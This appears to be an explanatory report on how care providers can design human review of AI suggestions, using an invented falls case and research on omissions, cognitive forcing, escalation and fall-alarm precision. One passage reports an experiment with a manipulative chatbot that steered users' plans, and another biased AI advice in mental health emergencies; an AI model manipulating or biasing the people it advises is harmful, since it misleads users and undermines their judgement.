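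A confidence score can be calibrated and still not help a reviewer decide which suggestions to check. For example, a tool that is right nine times out of ten could display 90% on every suggestion.

A language model's uncertainty is also hard to estimate. *U-Lens* (2026) describes several methods: developers can prompt the model to rate its confidence, use the probabilities it assigns to its words, or generate the answer several times and check whether the versions agree. Checking for agreement fails when the model makes the same false statement every time, and *SpanUQ* (2026) reports that this kind of uncertainty score is lowest on those errors. *When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers* (2025) found that a score calculated from word probabilities predicted errors much better on questions that needed little or no reasoning. Such a score may therefore be less useful when staff are deciding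 why somebody has fallen twice, which takes a good deal of reasoning.

Some designs attach uncertainty to parts of a draft instead of the whole. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compares one score for an entire answer with scores for each step of the argument and for individual words. With the more detailed scores, a busy reviewer could go straight to the doubtful sentence. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which highlighting helped people catch errors. They also cite one in which word-level signals reduced over-reliance but slowed people down and did not reliably help them decide when to trust the AI. *SpanUQ* adds that readers may reasonably assume someone has checked the text without highlights, although nobody has.

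For care plans, a sentence about what is uncertain will often be more useful than a number. A reviewer can work out what to investigate from "The notes do not show why she fell", but not from "61%". A supplier that wants to display a percentage should be able to explain what the percentage predicts and how it compared with outcomes among similar people.

### Finding what the draft leaves out

Even a well-calibrated score for each sentence would not reveal the missing tablet. Showing the source text beside the draft would not reveal it either if the screen showed only the entries that the tool had used. The reviewer could compare the proposal with both fall entries, find that the dates and details matched, and become more confident in it.

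Audits vary widely in how common they find omissions to be. *One note in three* (2026) examined 565 clinical notes from three AI products and classed 23.1% of the verified errors as omissions, compared with 54% to 86% in other published audits. It attributes much of the disagreement to how auditors look for errors. A provider therefore shouldn't rely on a supplier's low omission rate without knowing how the supplier looked for errors.

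Asking another AI model whether anything is missing does not solve the problem. Fox, who works for the AI company Composo, and colleagues tested eight designs of AI checker on pairs of notes, one correct and one with a known error. They measured how reliably each checker scored the flawed note lower, with 0.5 equal to guessing. Results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 when the flawed note contained something added or altered, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 when something was missing. Results improved when the AI first listed the facts in the conversation and then looked for each one in the note. But the better of two such methods still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of correct notes.

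A person can use the same approach, since "does this mention her medicines?" is easier to answer than "is anything missing?" A checklist of expected topics can prompt such questions. For a fall, it might include recent changes to medicines, dizziness, infection, pain, eyesight, footwear and lighting. *Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback* describes a version for handovers from the operating theatre to intensive care, in which an AI assistant listens to the conversation and displays the items that staff have not yet discussed.

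If the AI fills in the checklist, it must distinguish "no change found" from "not checked". Many homes keep medicines records in separate software, so a tool that reports "medicines: no changes" after reading only the daily notes would give staff false reassurance.

The other aid is a list of source entries that the draft did not use. A checklist can reveal a gap in the record, such as a missing note of what Mrs Hale had on her feet, but it cannot remind staff of something its designers did not foresee, such as a move to a room with a higher bed. A list of unused entries could include the move if somebody recorded it.

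Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested a list of this kind on medical summaries. Their software scores each sentence in the source on how important it is and how likely the summary is to omit it, then highlights the sentences that pass a threshold on both scores. Three clinicians, who all co-wrote the paper, did 75 reviews, about half of them with the highlights.

| Outcome | Without highlights | With highlights |
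|---|---|---|
| Omissions that the clinician marked or the software highlighted | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Omissions that the clinician marked | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The 79.0% figure includes every omission the software highlighted, even those the clinician ignored. The increase in omissions that clinicians marked themselves was not statistically significant. In an AI assessment of 70 edited summaries, editing reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points with or without the highlights. So the list put more of the missing facts on the screen, but there is no sign that more of them reached the edited summaries.

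False alarms may be part of the reason. Only 17.7% of the highlighted sentences were real omissions, although the clinicians' own choices were no more precise. In the researchers' wider tests, the software highlighted 26% to 29% of the source in radiology reports and recorded consultations, but 62% to 72% in longer documents such as hospital records. At that rate, a list of unused entries from a month of daily notes would include about two-thirds of the notes.

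Many unused entries are also unimportant. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found six omissions. When six doctors wrote the same notes by hand, they left out the same item in 21 of 36 cases, which suggests that some of the details mattered little. A list for care staff should therefore be short and relevant to the decision. If the decision is whether to change Mrs Hale's help with walking after a fall, the list should start with any new medicines and can leave out what she had for lunch.

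### A better screen for the falls case

The table sets out a better screen for the same invented suggestion, in the order in which a phone might display it.

| Part of the screen | What it shows | What the reviewer can see from it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal and change | "When Mrs Hale walks: one person → two people. Getting up from bed or a chair: no change." | The change does not cover the moments when she fell |
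| Not used in this suggestion | "Fri 4 Sept, 18:20, senior carer: GP has started a blood pressure tablet. First one taken tonight." | A possible cause, three days before the first fall |
| Entries used | Both fall entries in full, with time and author | She said that she felt dizzy, and both falls happened as she stood up |
| AI's inference | "Her walking has got worse. No entry records this." | Nobody has observed what the proposal assumes |
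| Falls checklist | "Blood pressure when standing: nothing recorded. Footwear: nothing recorded." | What staff could find out today |
| Not checked | "Medicines record, GP letters." | There may be other changes that the tool could not find |
| Staff conclusion | An empty box | The judgement is still hers to make |

The screen shows no percentage. It is longer than the poor version, and a reviewer in a hurry might read only the first two rows, so the tablet is in the second row, ahead of the evidence for the proposal. Putting the supporting entries first would make the argument tidier, but the reviewer would be more likely to stop reading before reaching the tablet.

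The software will list the tablet second only if it identifies the entry as important, and a tool that left the tablet out of its proposal might also leave it off the list. A simple rule that always displays new medicines after a fall would be more dependable than another judgement by the same AI. If the senior carer had recorded the tablet only in the medicines software, even that rule would find nothing in the daily notes, and the line "Not checked: medicines record" would be the reviewer's only prompt to check that record.

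## Accepting, editing and rejecting

After reading a suggestion, the reviewer has to respond to it, and the software then changes a record, a task list or an alert. The table sets out what a well-designed system would do next, and includes a "cannot tell" option for reviewers who don't know enough to decide.

| Action | What the reviewer does | What the system then changes | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
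| Accept | Lets the suggestion through as it stands | Puts the text in the record or plan and updates the tasks on staff phones | Restore the previous version and tell anyone who has worked from the new one |
| Edit | Changes the suggestion, then lets it through | Saves the edited text wherever the draft would have gone and keeps the AI's original | Restore either earlier version and tell anyone who has worked from the edited one |
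| Reject | Deletes the draft, dismisses the alert or sets the score aside | Leaves the plan alone and stops the same suggestion from coming back | Reopen it from a list of rejected suggestions |
| Cannot tell | Writes down what she would need to know | Keeps the current plan, plus any temporary precaution she adds, and passes the question on | Accept, edit or reject the suggestion later |

Without a "cannot tell" button, an unsure reviewer has to guess. Her guess then looks like a decision, and the next shift has no way of knowing she had doubts.

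Undoing an action corrects the record but not the care already given. If a care plan wrongly listed a resident as walking alone and was corrected after two days, several shifts will have read the error, and some staff will keep working from memory. The system should show who opened the wrong version, so that someone can tell them about the correction. A wrongly dismissed alert is even harder to undo, because a resident who has fallen may have been on the floor for an hour before anyone reopens it.

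### Defaults, buttons and bulk approval

A default is what happens if the reviewer does nothing. If a change to a care plan takes effect at midnight unless somebody objects, no one has to review it. The safer default is to leave the plan unchanged. For a fall alert, the safer default is to keep sounding and then go to another member of staff.

Pre-filled text is also a default. If the software starts every morning note with "Settled night, ate a good breakfast", a care worker who leaves the sentence in place may be recording something nobody saw. Boxes for things staff have to observe, such as how much a resident drank, should start empty.

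The choice of buttons can also favour acceptance. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes RisCanvi, software that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia. Officials see its assessment and can confirm or modify it, so they never have to record their own view. They reportedly disagreed with it 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rated high-risk went on to reoffend. An official can reasonably rate someone high-risk who never reoffends, so these figures don't show how many confirmations were mistakes. Still, officials disagreed so rarely with a weak predictor that there is reason to doubt they were checking much.

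*SimClinician* (2025) simulated psychologists' decisions and found that showing an "are you sure?" message when a reviewer rejected a suggestion raised acceptance of the AI's suggestions. Simulated psychologists are weak evidence about real ones, but the result is unsurprising if disagreeing takes more taps than agreeing. Murray advises designers to "make disagreement easy".

Bulk approval lets a reviewer accept many suggestions with one tap. A senior carer in a hurry to leave at the end of a shift might see "Approve all 14 notes". Thirteen may be harmless, while the other says that a resident who needs her drinks thickened had ordinary tea. Someone needs to check on her now if that note is true, or correct it if it is false. Bulk approval is reasonable only for suggestions that could do little harm if wrong, and only after the reviewer has opened each one.

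### Accepting part of a suggestion

Suppose the software rewrites a man's care plan after a hospital stay and makes nine changes, one of them wrong. If the reviewer can only accept or reject the whole plan, she must either accept the error or lose eight good changes. Reviewing each change separately avoids this, but it takes longer and can separate changes that belong together. If she accepts "stop using the standing aid" and rejects "use the hoist", the plan no longer includes instructions for moving him. The software should link changes like these, and the reviewer should read the finished plan before it takes effect.

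Editing has a similar problem, because a draft may repeat the same fact in the summary, the mobility section and the task list. If a reviewer corrects only the summary, the plan will contradict itself, and the care worker on the next shift may see only the uncorrected task list. The software should show the reviewer the other places where the fact appears, and keep the correction when it next updates the plan.

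### Rejection reasons and suggestions that return

Recording a short reason for rejecting a suggestion helps the next shift and, later, helps the provider measure how well its review works. The reviewer could choose a reason with one tap: untrue, out of date, wrong person, already done, not right for this resident, or other. A compulsory typed explanation would be more informative, but a tired reviewer may accept a doubtful suggestion to avoid typing, or enter only a full stop to get past the field.

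Without a record of the rejection, software that rereads the daily notes every night will find the same evidence and may well make the same suggestion to a different reviewer. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of accepting a particular wrong suggestion, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them accepts it within five nights is about 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). An agency worker on the fifth night could accept it without knowing that four colleagues had correctly rejected it.

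To prevent this, the system has to store the rejected proposal, the entries it was based on and the reason for the rejection. It should then hold back any proposal with the same meaning until there is relevant new evidence. Comparing the wording is not enough, because a language model may phrase the same proposal differently each night. When the proposal comes back, the screen should show who rejected it and why, and what has happened since.

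Holding back rejected suggestions is risky because the reviewer may have been wrong. A new fall should automatically reopen a rejected suggestion about falls, and every rejection should expire after a set time.

### Making people think before they accept

Some designers slow the reviewer down with *cognitive forcing*, which means building a step into a task that makes people think before they can go on. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions of it with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrate and chose a similar-tasting substitute. They received suggestions from a simulated AI that recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time.

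Buçinca and colleagues compared three ways of presenting an AI's suggestion with ordinary designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation straight away, and with no AI. In the first, people had to answer before they saw the suggestion and could then change their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

| Right ingredient picked out | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
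|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of questions people answered correctly when the AI was wrong, but they still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. It made almost no difference to the overall score, which implies that people also lost some of the benefit when the AI was right. The three versions of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show whether making people decide first works better than making them wait.

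Participants in the experiment found the forcing designs more complex, but on average they were almost as willing to use them (3.62 out of 5, against 3.78 for the ordinary designs), although researchers often cite the experiment as evidence that people dislike forcing. There was clearer evidence of a conflict between what people prefer and what helps them catch errors, because the more participants liked or trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. A provider that chooses software by asking staff which version they prefer could therefore choose the one that makes them most likely to accept wrong suggestions.

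### Deciding first or reacting to a draft

The order in which people see information has received more study than the other kinds of forcing. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports that AI-first decisions are faster and leave people more confident than human-first ones, but that people anchor on the AI's answer more often.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible problems in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw the AI's findings with the image, and the other recorded its own findings before seeing the AI's. When the AI flagged a problem, the first group agreed 71% of the time and the second 65%.

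On problems where radiologists usually agree, deciding first raised accuracy from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 96% to 94% when the AI was right. These differences are small, especially for a study this small. Deciding first took no longer, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

After recording their own view, the radiologists revised only about 5% of the findings on which they and the AI disagreed. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion. Recording a view first seems to anchor people to their own answer instead of the AI's. This is useful for a care worker who knows how a resident walks, but less so for a new colleague whose first guess is worse than the software's.

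Agudo and colleagues found a similar order effect in people judging whether defendants were guilty. Wrong AI assessments misled people more when they saw them before giving their own judgement. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of product reviews influenced people's ratings more when they came before the reviews than after. Showing a reviewer the source entries before the AI's proposal may therefore reduce the proposal's influence, even when she has no time to write down her own view.

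### Later tests of forcing

More recent experiments have produced mixed results. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, asked 398 people to write a short essay about the four-day working week and then look for errors in AI-written passages on the same subject. One group used a chatbot that discussed the essay from the start but wrote text only after the person had stated a position and a supporting claim.

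This group spent more time writing and less time checking the passages than people using an ordinary chatbot, so the total time was about the same. They also checked faster than people who had waited just as long for the chatbot to start writing, and spotted errors about as accurately. But the researchers recruited the waiting group separately, which weakens that comparison. In social care, similar software might prompt a care worker to write one line about what she saw before it drafts the visit note.

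Questions about a draft seem less promising. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks with an AI's plan and draft, some of which contained errors. Before judging the draft, some people had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither.

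The paper's summary recommends the question about assumptions. People who answered it accepted fewer flawed drafts than people who answered the "what if" question, but not significantly fewer than people who answered no questions. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the question about assumptions was associated with less accurate judgements than no question. Participants found the "what if" question more helpful. On this evidence, a provider has no good reason to add either question.

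In *AI Watchdog* (2026), a warning worked better on its own than when people also had to write a reply to it. The experiment had 150 people plan a trip and a work presentation with a manipulative chatbot. People without help followed the chatbot's steering 71.7% of the time, compared with 53.7% for those who saw a warning at the right moment. Warnings that required a written reply had no detectable benefit over no help, though with 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. *AI Watchdog* also cites work by Vejandla and colleagues (2026) in which cognitive forcing failed to counter biased AI advice about mental health emergencies.

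Asking reviewers to decide first therefore has the best support, though its benefit is modest and depends on how much they know. None of these experiments took place in a care service, and participants spent only about 15 minutes on Buçinca's experiment and an hour on Su's. The experiments cannot show whether care workers would still write thoughtful first answers after six months or just type "ok" to reach the next screen.

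### Matching the effort to the harm

Friction takes time that care staff don't have. If the software made 200 suggestions a day, a 30-second wait like the one in Buçinca's experiment would take 100 minutes. People also learn to click through a step they see all day that rarely changes anything. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports that people skim when there is too little friction and find it a burden when there is too much. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to language models, cites work in which cognitive forcing made automation bias worse, and mentions doctors' alert fatigue.

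The usual reply is to keep friction for decisions that could do serious harm. A provider could use three levels.

| Level | Care example | What a wrong acceptance could do | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | An activity note: "Joined in the singing after lunch" | Leave a small error in the record | Reads it and accepts with one tap; bulk approval is possible |
| Full | A mobility plan: one person helps instead of two | Injure someone the next time staff help her to stand | Sees the source entries and records her own view before the proposal appears, then decides item by item |
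| Restricted | Medicines or restraint: crushing a tablet, or raising bed rails | Cause serious harm, or wrongly take away someone's freedom | Cannot accept it alone; someone with the right authority examines the case and decides |

The level should depend on what the suggestion contains, not the type of document. "Joined in the singing after lunch, coughing a lot since" is still an activity note, but the cough might mean that food has entered the person's airway. Simple rules could move any mention of swallowing, medicines, falls or restraint up a level. Some of these moves would be unnecessary, but an AI that had missed the importance of the cough could hardly be relied on to choose the level.

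For restricted decisions, the software should probably flag a concern without recommending an action. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in mental health crises. Recommendations from a biased AI made both groups choose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the AI gave descriptive flags instead, their decisions were as unbiased as they had been without it. By the same reasoning, showing staff "he got out of bed four times last night" is safer than showing them "raise the bed rails".

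One objection is that extra steps may add least where the danger is greatest, because people may already take more care when more is at stake. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reports that people over-rely on AI less when the benefit of a right answer is large. In Fogliato's study, the order effect was clear for minor problems but almost disappeared for those that could threaten the dog's life. But experienced radiologists know which findings are dangerous. The three levels would do most for reviewers without that knowledge, such as a care worker on her first shift who may not know that a particular resident could choke on ordinary tea.

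The effort needed to reject a suggestion also has to match the harm a wrong rejection could cause. A worker can dismiss a fall alert with one tap, and if the alert was right, the resident stays on the floor. Workers should be able to dismiss the alert only after someone has looked into the room.

### The review time budget

Suppose a care home has 50 residents and its software makes four suggestions a day about each, or 200 in all. Reviewing them takes 100 minutes at 30 seconds each, but 10 hours at three minutes each, which is most of a long shift for one person. Thirty seconds is enough to read a short note, but three minutes is more realistic if the reviewer has to open the source entries and think.

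The three levels reduce the total without making it small. The split in this example is invented.

| Level | Suggestions a day | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 170 | 15 seconds | 42.5 minutes |
| Full | 25 | 3 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Restricted | 5 | 15 minutes | 75 minutes |
| All | 200 | | 3 hours 12.5 minutes |

Some of the time spent checking suggestions replaces other work. If a draft note saves a care worker four minutes of writing and takes one minute to check, the worker saves three minutes overall, though checking may take longer in practice. A proposed care plan change or a new alert usually gives staff an extra job, so the home has to find time for it.

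The number of suggestions should therefore depend on how much time staff have to review them. If the manager can protect one hour a day for full checks, reviewers can fully check 20 suggestions at three minutes each. If the software produces 60 a day, reviewers will either check 20 fully and quickly tap through the other 40, or spend one minute on each, and the log may show 60 approvals in both cases.

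The software can give staff fewer suggestions to review by combining five about one resident into one, and by not drafting notes that take ten seconds to write by hand. It can also hold back its weaker suggestions, though some good ones will be lost. If there are still too many, the provider has to pay for more review time or use the software for fewer tasks.

### Mrs Hale's suggestion

At 4.40 on the Friday afternoon, the senior carer on shift, who had last Friday off, receives the proposal that two people should help Mrs Hale to walk. The proposal concerns mobility, so it needs a full check. Her phone first shows the two fall entries and prompts her to enter what she thinks should change. She types, "She falls getting up, not walking. Someone should be with her when she stands."

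The proposal appears only then, with the entry about the blood pressure tablet. If the senior carer accepted it, the resident would wait longer to walk and still have no help getting up. Rejecting it as "not right for this resident" would be fair, but would leave the plan as it was before both falls. The senior carer could edit it to say that one person stays beside the resident when she gets up, but that might close the matter without anyone asking about the tablet.

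The senior carer opens the medicines software and sees that Mrs Hale's next tablet is due at six. If the tablet is making her dizzy, another dose could lead to a third fall in the night. Missing a prescribed dose could also harm her, and the carer has neither the training nor the authority to decide to withhold it. Nobody has measured Mrs Hale's blood pressure when she stands.

The senior carer adds a temporary precaution: one person stays with Mrs Hale whenever she gets up. Then she presses "cannot tell" and writes, "New BP tablet since last Friday. Is it making her dizzy? Next one due at 6."

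## Escalating uncertain and urgent cases

The senior carer's question about Mrs Hale's tablet has to reach someone who can answer it before six o'clock. An escalation route has a trigger, a recipient, a time limit, instructions for the person's care in the meantime, and a reply to whoever raised the concern. The last two are easy to leave out. A care worker who reports a swallowing problem at eleven still has to serve lunch at half past twelve, so she needs to know what the resident can safely eat until someone answers. If she never hears what happened, she can't learn whether she was right to report it.

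### What starts an escalation

Software can automatically escalate a suggestion when its confidence is low, when the records conflict, or when the suggestion mentions a topic on a fixed list, such as choking, restraint or an unexplained bruise. A low-confidence trigger depends on a calibrated score and misses every mistake the tool makes confidently. A conflict trigger can catch a care plan that lists ordinary food for a man whose hospital letter specifies puréed food, but only if somebody has uploaded the letter. The fixed list is the crudest trigger, since it flags harmless entries and misses misspelt words, but a manager can read the whole list and test it in an afternoon by typing in sample notes.

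Staff notice things that never reach the software. *Recognition and management of acute functional decline in older people* (Moore, Glogowska and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 25 UK care home staff about residents who had suddenly become less able to do things. Staff recognised this decline from small changes from what was normal for the person, describing residents as "not themselves" or "a bit off". Many thought that care workers without clinical training noticed first, because they spent the most time with residents. Staff found decline harder to recognise in people whose condition varies from day to day, such as some residents with severe dementia, because a bad day can look like the start of an illness.

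A worker's remark that someone is "not herself" should therefore be enough to start an escalation, without a code or a typed justification. Staff should also be able to escalate a suggestion that the software scores at 99%. The fixed list should still apply when the worker on shift sees nothing wrong.

### Who receives it in England, and how soon

| Case | Who receives it | How soon | Care in the meantime |
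|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected abuse: a draft note mentions bruises shaped like fingers | The home's safeguarding lead or registered manager, who refers it to the council's adult safeguarding team. Staff go straight to the council if the manager may be involved, and call 999 if someone is in danger | The lead at once; the council the same day | Keep the person safe and away from the suspected abuser |
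| Mental capacity or deprivation of liberty: a proposed plan stops a resident from going out alone | The registered manager, who arranges a capacity assessment and applies to the council if the plan would deprive the resident of liberty | Before the plan takes effect. In an emergency, a care home can authorise a deprivation of liberty for up to seven days while the council considers it | Use the least restrictive way of keeping the person safe |
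| Medicines: a new tablet may be causing harm | The GP practice or a pharmacist; NHS 111, the urgent advice line, when they are closed; 999 for a severe reaction | Before the next dose | Watch for side effects, and get advice before giving or withholding the dose |
| Sudden deterioration: a resident becomes confused and breathless | 999 if life may be in danger; otherwise the nurse on site, the GP or NHS 111 | Within minutes | Stay with the person and repeat the observations |
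| Disagreement with family: a daughter objects to a proposed change | The registered manager. If the resident cannot make the decision, an attorney or court-appointed deputy may have the power to make it. The Court of Protection settles the hardest disputes | Before the change takes effect, with a first reply to the family within a working day | Keep to the current plan unless it is unsafe |

The seven-day limit comes from the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, the legal checks that apply when a care home or hospital takes away the freedom of someone who cannot consent. Councils often take far longer than a week to decide. The safeguards do not cover people living in their own homes, where the Court of Protection has to authorise a deprivation of liberty. Most of the other time limits are working limits that a provider could adopt, and local safeguarding policies may set their own.

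Councils have not settled whether AI should be used at all in some of these cases. Contributors to Lacey's briefing asked whether staff should use AI even to transcribe or summarise capacity assessments, safeguarding work and decisions about liberty. Until this is settled, providers should treat these topics as restricted decisions, which the software flags without recommending an action.

### When to hand a decision over

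A care worker can't ring the GP about every doubt. One rule is to escalate when the chance of being wrong (*p*), multiplied by the harm a mistake would do (*H*), is greater than the cost of escalating (*C*):

*p* × *H* > *C*

The cost includes the recipient's time and any harm that comes from waiting for the answer.

The rule comes from research on automatic classification. A classifier with a *reject option* can decline to answer, but it incurs a penalty for doing so. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) credits Chow's 1970 work on the trade-off between errors and rejections. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.04 for a rejection, the classifier should decline whenever its best answer has more than a 4% chance of being wrong.

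That calculation leaves out what happens after the rejection. Later work on *learning to defer* includes the person who takes over, because that person can also be wrong. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), Madras and colleagues introduced the problem, and researchers usually give each expert a separate penalty that can vary from case to case. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proves that, with several experts and no penalty for deferring itself, the software should keep a decision if it is at least as likely to be right about that case as any of the experts, and otherwise send it to the expert most likely to be right.

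When a care home escalates a case, it has to consider both the chance that the person it asks will be wrong and the burden of asking. Suppose, using invented numbers, that software drafts a note attributing a resident's sleepiness to a bad night. The senior carer agrees, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the resident has an infection, and she counts a missed infection as 100 points of harm. She could ring an advice line or ask for a nurse to visit.

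| Choice | Chance of missing an infection | Expected harm | Cost of escalating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide alone | 10% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Ring the advice line | 7% | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Ask a nurse to visit | 2% | 2 | 6 | 8 |

Under the simple rule, the senior carer should ring the advice line, because 10 is more than 4. But the adviser can't see the resident and would miss most of the same infections, so the call would remove only 3 points of expected harm, fewer than the 4 counted against it. The nurse is the better choice if she can come soon. If she can't come until morning, the delay might add another 10 points, and waiting for her would be the worst of the three options.

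Nobody in a care home knows these probabilities. Serious infections are too rare for one senior carer to learn how often she misses them, and if a sleepy resident recovers without treatment, nobody finds out whether she had an infection. The recipient's reliability also changes, such as when a regular GP goes on leave. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) extends the rule to experts whose chance of being right varies over time, but it assumes that the same evidence keeps pointing to the same answer. In care, the meaning of the evidence can change too. Sleeping until ten may be a warning sign in a woman who always gets up at six, but ordinary for her a year later.

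The harms are also hard to compare. A missed infection and a wrongly locked door harm the resident in different ways, while the care worker has to deal with an irritated GP and may give that more weight than the resident would.

The rule is more useful to a manager choosing escalation triggers in advance than to a care worker deciding on the spot. If missing a case of abuse counted as 1,000 points of harm and telling the safeguarding lead counted as four, a suspicion would be worth reporting whenever the chance of abuse was above 0.4%. No one can tell a 0.4% chance from a 0.2% one, so the provider may as well require staff to report every suspicion.

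### RESTORE2, NEWS2 and SBARD

Some English care homes already have an escalation route for physical illness, RESTORE2 (Recognise Early Soft Signs, Take Observations, Respond and Escalate). GPs and ambulance services helped to develop its escalation protocol, according to Hampshire and Isle of Wight ICB, the NHS board for the area where RESTORE2 began.

The form starts with soft signs, such as eating less or seeming dizzy, which staff compare with a description of what is normal for the resident. They then take observations and work out a National Early Warning Score, or NEWS2, from breathing rate, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and alertness or new confusion. The last part, SBARD, organises the phone call under five headings: Situation, Background, Assessment, Recommendation and Decision. Under Decision, staff record what the two people on the call agreed, so the form already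 includes part of the reply.

Hospitals use NEWS2 too, and its standard responses assume a hospital's staff. The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) requires an urgent response for a score of 5 or 6, and an urgent or emergency response from a team with critical care skills for 7 or more. A residential home without nurses has no such team. The College's *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) requires checks at least every 12 hours for a score of 0, rising to at least hourly for a score of 5. Even hospitals vary in how they escalate a high score, according to the College's *So you've calculated the NEWS2 score*.

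There is little good evidence that these tools help residents. *Which acute deterioration tools are used in long-term care facilities* (Barker, Eastaugh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 26 studies and found none that reported how using a tool compared with ordinary care. In the only randomised study, none of the nursing homes used the tools as planned, and five homes filled in a total of 16 warning forms during a ten-month pilot. None of the 26 studies collected data on residents' experience. Staff often said that the tools, particularly SBAR (an earlier version without the Decision heading), gave them confidence and made it easier to talk to clinicians.

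One English study in the review analysed 19,604 early warning scores from care homes. When staff took a score because they were worried about a resident, 62% of the scores were low (0 to 2) and 17% were 5 or more. The figures don't show how many of the low-scoring residents were ill, but staff shouldn't drop a concern just because of a low score. A Swedish study of suspected infections, also in the review, concluded that a nursing assistant's sense that a resident is "not as usual" deserves a lot of weight.

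The most favourable figures come from Health Innovation Network, which promotes RESTORE2. Its *RESTORE2 Resource Pack for health and care stakeholders* (2023) reports that 999 calls fell by 8.4% in nursing homes that used the tool and rose by 1.5% in those that didn't. In residential homes, calls fell by 31.1% with the tool and by 14.1% without it. The pack doesn't give the number of homes or explain how the two groups differed, and homes that take up a new tool may well already be better organised. A fall in 999 calls is also an improvement only if staff still make the necessary ones.

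Nwolise, Peters and colleagues spoke to or surveyed 35 staff from 34 homes for *Implementation of RESTORE2 in Care Homes in England* (2024). Few of the homes used the whole tool. Residential staff found NEWS2 complicated, and some weren't sure that taking observations was part of their job. One manager described GPs who disagreed about whether care staff should take observations. Some said district nurses would do it, but "the district nurses don't turn up". Of the 16 managers who answered a question about the tool's effect on care, eight thought it had made a positive difference, five were unsure and three thought it had made no difference.

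Homes with digital records also complained that RESTORE2 is a paper form, so staff entered observations in the software and then copied them out by hand to work out the score. AI care software could usefully take over the copying, calculate the score by fixed arithmetic, and fill in the Background section with recent falls, new medicines and earlier readings, each with its source entry. Staff would still have to take the measurements and write their own Assessment. They would also have to check the filled-in form, because it would itself be an AI suggestion, and a caller who read it out unchecked could give a doctor the wrong medicine or date.

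### Alerts that need an answer in minutes

A resident who has fallen can't wait for a call-back, so a sensor alert needs a shorter route. It might go first to the nearest care worker, then to all staff on that floor after one minute and to the senior on duty after three, stopping once someone has looked into the room.

At night, staff will find nothing wrong on most of those visits. Suppose a 40-bed home has one fall every ten nights, and its sensors detect 90% of falls and raise four false alarms a night. Over ten nights, staff can expect 0.9 real alerts and 40 false ones, so about 2% of alerts are real. *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology* calls this share *precision*.

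| Sensors | Real alerts in ten nights | False alerts in ten nights | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.9 | 40 | 2.2% |
| Detect every fall | 1 | 40 | 2.4% |
| Half as many false alarms | 0.9 | 20 | 4.3% |
| One false alarm a week | 0.9 | 1.4 | 39% |

The assumed number of falls is reasonable. *Robots in Nursing Homes* gives an average of 1.7 falls a year per nursing home resident in the United States, which is 68 a year for 40 residents. If half happen at night, there is a night-time fall about every 11 nights.

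Under the hand-over rule, staff should still answer every alert. A 2% chance that someone is lying hurt on the floor easily justifies a three-minute walk, and 41 walks in ten nights take only about two hours. But a worker who ignored every alert would be right 98% of the time, and each false alarm gives her another reason to ignore the next alert. When staff respond more slowly or stop responding as a result, it is called *alarm fatigue*. It made up about a fifth of the mentions of barriers in *Alarming and/or Alerting Device Effectiveness in Reducing Falls in Long-Term Care*, a review of fall alarms.

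Suppliers' accuracy figures can make false alarms look rarer than they are. A detector that classifies movement all day has thousands of chances to be wrong. In *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning*, a detector correctly ignored 95.5% of harmless movements (its specificity) but still raised more than five false alarms an hour. Tests on people unlike care home residents can also mislead. The wearable sensor in *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* raised no false alarms in 28 hours with five young adults. With nine care home residents, it detected the only fall in 214 hours and raised ten false alarms.

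The most detailed recent figures come from a Japanese home for people with Parkinson's disease and similar conditions. In *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection*, Kamo, Oyama and colleagues (2026) put ceiling cameras in residents' rooms and checked 6,272 hours of video for falls. The AI detected 39 of the 74 falls, and 45.3% of its alerts were for real falls. Staff reported only 21 falls, all of them real. After an update, the AI detected a larger share of falls (23 of 34), but 41.8% of its alerts were real. The comparison is rough because the residents were different and only six people accounted for all the falls.

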